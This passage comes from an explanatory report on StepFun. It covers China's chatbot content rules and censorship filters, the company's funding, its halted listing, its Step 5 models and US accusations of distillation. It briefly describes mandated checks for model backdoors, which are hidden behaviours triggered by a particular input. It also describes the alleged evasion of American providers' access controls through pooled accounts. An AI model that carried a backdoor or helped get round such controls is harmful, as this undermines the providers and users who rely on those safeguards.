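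Other changes affect companies with a range of products like StepFun's. The question banks must now cover every language a service supports and every kind of content it generates, including images, audio and video. Providers must regularly check their models for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger. Models that run on a user's own device must have an official activation process, a keyword filter and safety logs that can be uploaded or exported. The content rules therefore still apply to StepFun's models as the company moves into phones.

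TC260 had earlier told providers to take measures such as suspending service after a user entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in one day. The 2025 standard lets each provider set its own thresholds but requires it to announce the rule to users.

### Where a provider can meet the rules

A provider can control what a chatbot says at three points: when it selects the training data, when it trains the model to respond to users, and when the finished service handles a message.

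Before training, the provider must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and filter the rest with keywords, classification models and human checks. TC260 also barred the use of information that the authorities block under China's cybersecurity rules. This may leave little training text about a banned subject, so the model's answers may be incomplete even when it doesn't refuse. Filters still miss some material. The 96% pass mark allows up to 160 faulty items in a sample of 4,000, and the same proportion of a training set with trillions of tokens would be a very large amount of text.

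The next opportunity is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. People write or select suitable answers and refusals, and the training makes similar responses more likely. The 2025 standard suggests that a provider collect questions that cause risky answers, train the model on them and test it again, or fine-tune it on examples labelled for safety. A second person must approve every safety label.

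Filters on the running service are the last step. They can check the user's message before it reaches the model and the answer before the user sees it. A keyword filter is fast but cannot tell a history lesson from a slogan that uses the same words. A classification model considers more of the context but also makes mistakes. The provider can update either kind of filter within hours, without retraining the model, so filters are well suited to sudden news events.

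A provider cannot rely on these last filters alone, because the model itself must reach the 90% pass mark. Both standards apply the mark to "model-generated content", defined as the model's direct output before any other processing. This is consistent with the Guangzhou guide, under which applicants provide one test account with the additional content controls and another without them, so reviewers can see how the model behaves when nothing else screens its answers.

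A downloaded model retains the effects of data selection and fine-tuning, which are stored in its parameters, but does not include the online service's filter. If StepFun trained Step-1 to meet the standard, some of that behaviour could have passed into Step-Audio-Chat, the downloadable speech model based on Step-1. This is an inference, and further training may have changed the behaviour.

Which of these methods StepFun used in Yuewen is unconfirmed. The rules make some combination of all three likely, but they do not show which questions the chatbot refused, how it answered the permitted ones, or whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

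### Evidence on political refusals

No published test of political refusals is known to include Yuewen or any other StepFun model. The closest result is Step-1V's safety and responsibility score in the study by Zhenhui Jiang, Li and Xu. That category is too broad to show how the model handled political questions, and the study tested image reading rather than the chatbot.

DeepSeek's chatbot has attracted wide criticism for complying with Chinese censorship. Yuewen probably has similar restrictions because StepFun operates under the same rules as DeepSeek. StepFun's restrictions may be stricter or looser, however, because each company writes its own keyword list and question banks and trains its own model.

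A useful test would ask the StepAI app and StepFun's API the same political questions in Chinese and English, repeating each question several times. Differences between the app's answers and the API's would suggest a filter in one of them. The test would also need to compare the answers with reliable accounts, because counting refusals would miss answers that are fluent and polite but incomplete.

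### The case for the rules and the case against

According to Article 1 of the Interim Measures, the rules are meant to promote the healthy development of generative AI, protect national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, has said that generative AI services are "forcefully driving economic and societal growth" (Ben Jiang, *More than 600 million on mainland now use LLMs amid rapid growth*). Regulators had approved 188 models by then, at a rate of more than one a day over the previous six months, so registration had not kept large numbers of companies out of the market.

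Regulators elsewhere would also recognise many of the 31 risks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre that translated both standards, counts algorithmic bias, the disclosure of personal information and copyright infringement among the internationally recognised ones. The limit on refusing permitted questions keeps chatbots from avoiding every difficult subject. A provider that trains on users' messages must let them opt out, and the standards suggest that the option should take no more than four clicks to reach.

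Critics object to the political part of TC260's document. CSET's note on the document describes the guidelines on questions about China's political system and history as specific to the country's "tightly censored" internet. The wording supports this criticism. "Harms the image of the state" has no exception for true statements, so an accurate account of an official failure could count as a risk. The clause on other prohibited content has no clear limit. A company that could lose its registration has a strong reason to block more than the text requires, and the public cannot check whether it does, because the keyword lists and question banks go to the regulator, not to users.

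The bank of questions that the chatbot must answer makes this problem harder to see. When the chatbot refuses a question, users at least know that the subject is restricted, but they cannot tell from a confident answer about Chinese history what the company's training data or fine-tuning left out.

In its note on the 2025 standard, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the more demanding measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. StepFun, for example, went from Step-1 to the official version of Step-2 in four months. Both standards require a provider to have a process for repeating its safety assessment after an important update, but they leave the assessment to the provider.

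## StepFun among China's "AI tigers"

The "AI tigers" are six Chinese startups that became known for training general language models: Zhipu (Z.ai), Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, 01.AI and StepFun. Investors and the press spread the label, in Chinese 大模型六小虎 ("six little tigers of large models"), but it is unknown who used it first.

The label reflects funding and attention rather than any test of the companies' models. By early 2024, investors valued each of the six at more than $1 billion. DeepSeek, the most obvious omission, grew without outside investors, and in June 2026 Guo was still describing reports of its first external funding round.

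An earlier, similar label was a poor predictor of success. The image-recognition company Megvii was one of the "four little dragons" of Chinese AI in the 2010s. According to Guo, it raised 14 billion yuan, lost 15 billion, and withdrew its application to list on the stock market after five and a half years. Its co-founder and former chief executive, Yin Qi, became StepFun's chairman in January 2026.

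The six companies have since gone very different ways. The market values in the table are from Guo's comparison of June 2026.

| Company | Main strategy | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Private systems for government and business clients | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, worth nearly HK$500 billion |
| MiniMax | Consumer products and overseas markets | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, worth nearly HK$150 billion |
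| Moonshot | General-purpose models | Had just raised $2 billion and was in no hurry to list |
| StepFun | Models built into phones and cars | Preparing to list in Hong Kong |
| Baichuan | Medical AI | Had left the competition in general models |
| 01.AI | Business applications | Had left the competition in general models |

Some investors now see Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun as the four with enough capital to stay in the race, Cheng reports.

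### From a late start to phones and cars

By the time StepFun drew attention, earlier startups had taken much of the available money. Its first funding round relied on the founders' personal contacts at the investment firms HongShan, Qiming Venture Partners and IDG Capital. Even so, according to Cheng, it was the only one of the six to reach a valuation of $1 billion in its first round.

StepFun released eleven models in 2024, including Step-1, Step-2 and several for images. It did not join that year's competition for chatbot users, in which quarterly marketing budgets for Moonshot's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao reached hundreds of millions of yuan. The company told 36Kr that more users would have meant larger losses, that user data was of limited use for training, and that people attracted by advertising might not stay. Investors kept asking about this decision, and the funding round that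 began in mid-2024 was StepFun's most difficult.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 for anyone to download, which made it harder for other Chinese startups to charge for closed models. StepFun had kept Step-1 and Step-2 closed. In February it and the carmaker Geely released the weights of two models, Step-Audio and the video generator Step-Video-T2V. In April StepFun launched its own reasoning model, Step R1-V-Mini. The timing suggests a response to DeepSeek, though StepFun must have begun work on the February models before R1 came out.

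StepFun chose devices largely by elimination. People familiar with the company told 36Kr that it saw little willingness to pay for chatbot subscriptions in China, expected a price war with cloud providers over API access, and considered custom projects hard to scale. A model inside a phone or a car is harder to replace than one a developer calls through an API. One executive described StepFun as "closer to being China's xAI plus Tesla" than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

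StepFun says its models had reached more than 42 million devices by early 2026, through partners such as the phone makers Oppo, Honor and ZTE. Cheng writes that they served nearly 20 million users a day, but the Chinese term in Guo's article (人次) counts uses, so one person may be counted several times. Cheng's wording could mean that API calls from devices rose by nearly 170% in each of three consecutive quarters, a twentyfold increase overall. Guo gives 170% as the total for the three quarters, or about 39% a quarter, which is far more plausible.

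StepFun aimed to reach one million vehicles in 2026. Yin also chairs Afari (千里科技), a car technology company in which Geely is the controlling shareholder. StepFun supplies the models, Afari turns them into products, and Geely puts them in its cars. This gives StepFun a dependable customer, but Guo questions whether it can find equally close partners outside Geely.

StepFun then started making phones. On 13 July 2026 it unveiled the STEPX Neo, with an operating system called Step AOS and an AI agent called Amoo, according to the Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網. An agent carries out tasks for the user, such as operating apps. The phone went on sale in October for 3,999 yuan, including a year's access to StepFun's models. It competes directly with phones from the manufacturers that account for much of StepFun's installed base, including ZTE, which is also an investor in StepFun.

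### Funding and revenue

智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026) lists StepFun's three most recent funding rounds. 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) reports that the last round closed in May and brought the total for the year to more than 20 billion yuan.

| Round | Amount | Investors include |
|---|---|---|
| Series B, December 2024 | Several hundred million dollars | Tencent, Qiming, 5Y Capital, Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment |
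| Series B+, January 2026 | More than 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) | Tencent, 5Y Capital, Huaqin |
| Pre-listing round, May 2026 | Nearly $2.5 billion | Huaqin, Longcheer, OmniVision, ZTE, Hong Kong Investment Corporation |

Many of the newer investors make hardware. Huaqin and Longcheer build phones for other brands, and OmniVision makes image sensors. Sources disagree about when Hong Kong Investment Corporation, which the city's government owns, first invested. 鉅亨網 dates its first purchase to May 2026, but Cheng lists it as an investor in the earlier Series B round.

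StepFun's revenue is small beside these sums. According to Guo, the company put its 2025 revenue at about 500 million yuan and forecast 1.2 billion for 2026. In June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that key investors had proposed a valuation of up to $12 billion, or about 81 billion yuan, roughly 68 times the forecast revenue. If all the 2025 revenue had come from the 42 million devices, StepFun would have earned about 12 yuan from each.

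### The halted listing

StepFun had to change its legal structure before it could list. Many Chinese technology companies raise foreign money through a variable interest entity (VIE), in which an offshore company controls the Chinese business by contract rather than ownership. Chinese regulators have become wary of this arrangement. Of the 470 companies that had filed for overseas listings under the current rules by 17 April 2026, only 28 used a VIE, according to Caixin Global's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026). StepFun converted its Shanghai business into a joint-stock company on 3 April, ahead of its competitors, so that the Chinese company could sell shares directly in Hong Kong.

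*The Wall Street Journal* expected StepFun to apply for a listing as early as 8 June, but whether it did is unconfirmed. On 24 November, China's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the Communist Party chief of Shanghai, for "suspected severe violations of discipline and law". StepFun suspended its listing plan shortly afterwards, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the Reuters report, which was published on 4 December. Infinigence, a Shanghai supplier of computing power, also suspended its listing plan.

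The connection is state investment. Chen Jining had made AI central to Shanghai's economic plans, and nearly every AI company in the city sought his support, one person told Reuters. StepFun's investors include funds of the Shanghai municipal and district governments, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure ahead of IPO*. China's securities regulator is now reviewing technology investments linked to Chen, including those of the $2.2 billion Shanghai Future Industries Fund. Faisal does not list StepFun among that fund's holdings, but government records show that StepFun received support from another state investor, Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment.

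Reuters did not establish wrongdoing by StepFun or any other company in its report. StepFun did not respond to its request for comment. Two of Reuters' sources expected some of the delays to ease once Shanghai has a new party chief. StepFun has just raised nearly $2.5 billion, so it probably has enough money to wait, although its investors cannot easily sell their shares until it lists.

### From Step-3 to Step 5

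After Step-3, StepFun concentrated on fast, cheap models. It released Step 3.5 Flash in February 2026 and Step 3.7 Flash, which also reads images, in late May. Its next flagship, Step 5 Preview, followed on 20 September. StepFun's *阶跃发布旗舰模型 Step 5 Preview* (2026) describes an MoE model with 600 billion parameters, 27 billion of them active, and a context window of one million tokens. The model has nearly twice as many parameters as Step-3 but uses fewer for each token, and it is much smaller than Step-2.

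StepFun designed the model for long tasks that an agent carries out with little supervision. In one test, the model spent about 22 hours improving software for an Nvidia H100 chip, running each version and returning to the best one whenever a change made it slower. The software reached 508 trillion operations per second, against 493 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In another test, the model had 24 hours to improve a smaller model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The score rose from 53.3% to 60%, or about two more correct answers out of 30. Claude Opus 5 achieved the same result.

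StepFun promised to publish the weights on 15 October, and they are now available in its *Step-5-Preview* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

The finished Step 5 came out on 1 December with the same basic design as the preview. It uses 53% fewer output tokens per task than the preview, which lowers the average cost per task by 36%, according to 爱范儿's *国产大模型再迎新进展！阶跃 Step 5 发布，智能与效率同步提升* (2026). At first, customers could use it only through an API. Faisal (2026), in *StepFun Ships Step 5, a 600B-Parameter Model*, reports that StepFun has yet to publish the weights.

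### The distillation accusation

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation" of American models. The six were four AI tigers (StepFun, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions or tasks, collects its answers, and trains the new model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models. The agencies object to Chinese companies distilling American models by evading access controls and breaking the providers' terms of use.

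U.S. agencies accuse StepFun of using several Claude and GPT-5 models to improve the coding and agent abilities of a model called Step 4, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). StepFun allegedly pooled employees' accounts and spread its requests across them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* dates the alleged activity to late 2025 and early 2026.

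The accusation therefore does not concern Step-1, Step-1V or Step-2, which StepFun released in 2024, before GPT-5 existed. StepFun appears never to have released a model called Step 4. In June 2026 Guo counted only the Step-1 to Step-3 series, and the next flagship was Step 5 Preview. It is not known whether StepFun used Step 4, or data collected for it, in Step 5.

China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". Neither ministry addressed the details about individual companies. StepFun did not answer a request for comment, and no later reply is known.

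The agencies are specific about models and methods, which makes their account more credible than a general complaint. But it comes from one side of a trade dispute, and outsiders would need account records from Anthropic or OpenAI to check it. The agencies' suggestion that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the activity is weaker, since, as SecureWorld notes, they present no direct evidence of state direction.

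### Does StepFun belong in the first rank?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of several evaluations in its Intelligence Index. In September 2026, Step 5 Preview scored 44 on the index, where the median was 25, and ranked 25th of 200 comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Step 5 Preview*. The model cost $2.70 per million output tokens, compared with a median of $10, but its lower price was partly offset by its higher token use. It generated 160 million tokens to complete the evaluation, while the median model generated 90 million.

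The index later changed to harder tests, on which the same preview scored 29, according to Artificial Analysis' *StepFun*. The finished Step 5 scored 40, a large improvement on the preview. The 44 came from the older, easier index, so the 40 is not a decline.

StepFun says Step 5 ranks first in the world among tested models known to have fewer than a trillion parameters. That is an achievement for a model of its cost, but the condition excludes Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3 and the leading American models, whose developers do not disclose parameter counts.

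StepFun's standing was weaker earlier in the year. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a list of 85 models from 7 June, ranks MiniMax's M3 eighth and a Z.ai model fourteenth, with no StepFun model in the top fourteen. The comparison is a little unfair, since StepFun had built its newest model at the time, Step 3.7 Flash, for speed and low cost.

The "AI tiger" label suits StepFun better than it suits Baichuan and 01.AI, because StepFun still trains competitive general models and has the money to continue. But the label overstates StepFun's position if it implies equality with Zhipu and MiniMax, which completed their listings and were worth about $64 billion and $19 billion in June. The highest valuation investors proposed for StepFun was $12 billion. Step 5 has brought StepFun technically close to the leading Chinese developers, mainly on cost. Its commercial position depends more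 on whether phone makers keep using its models now that it sells its own phone.
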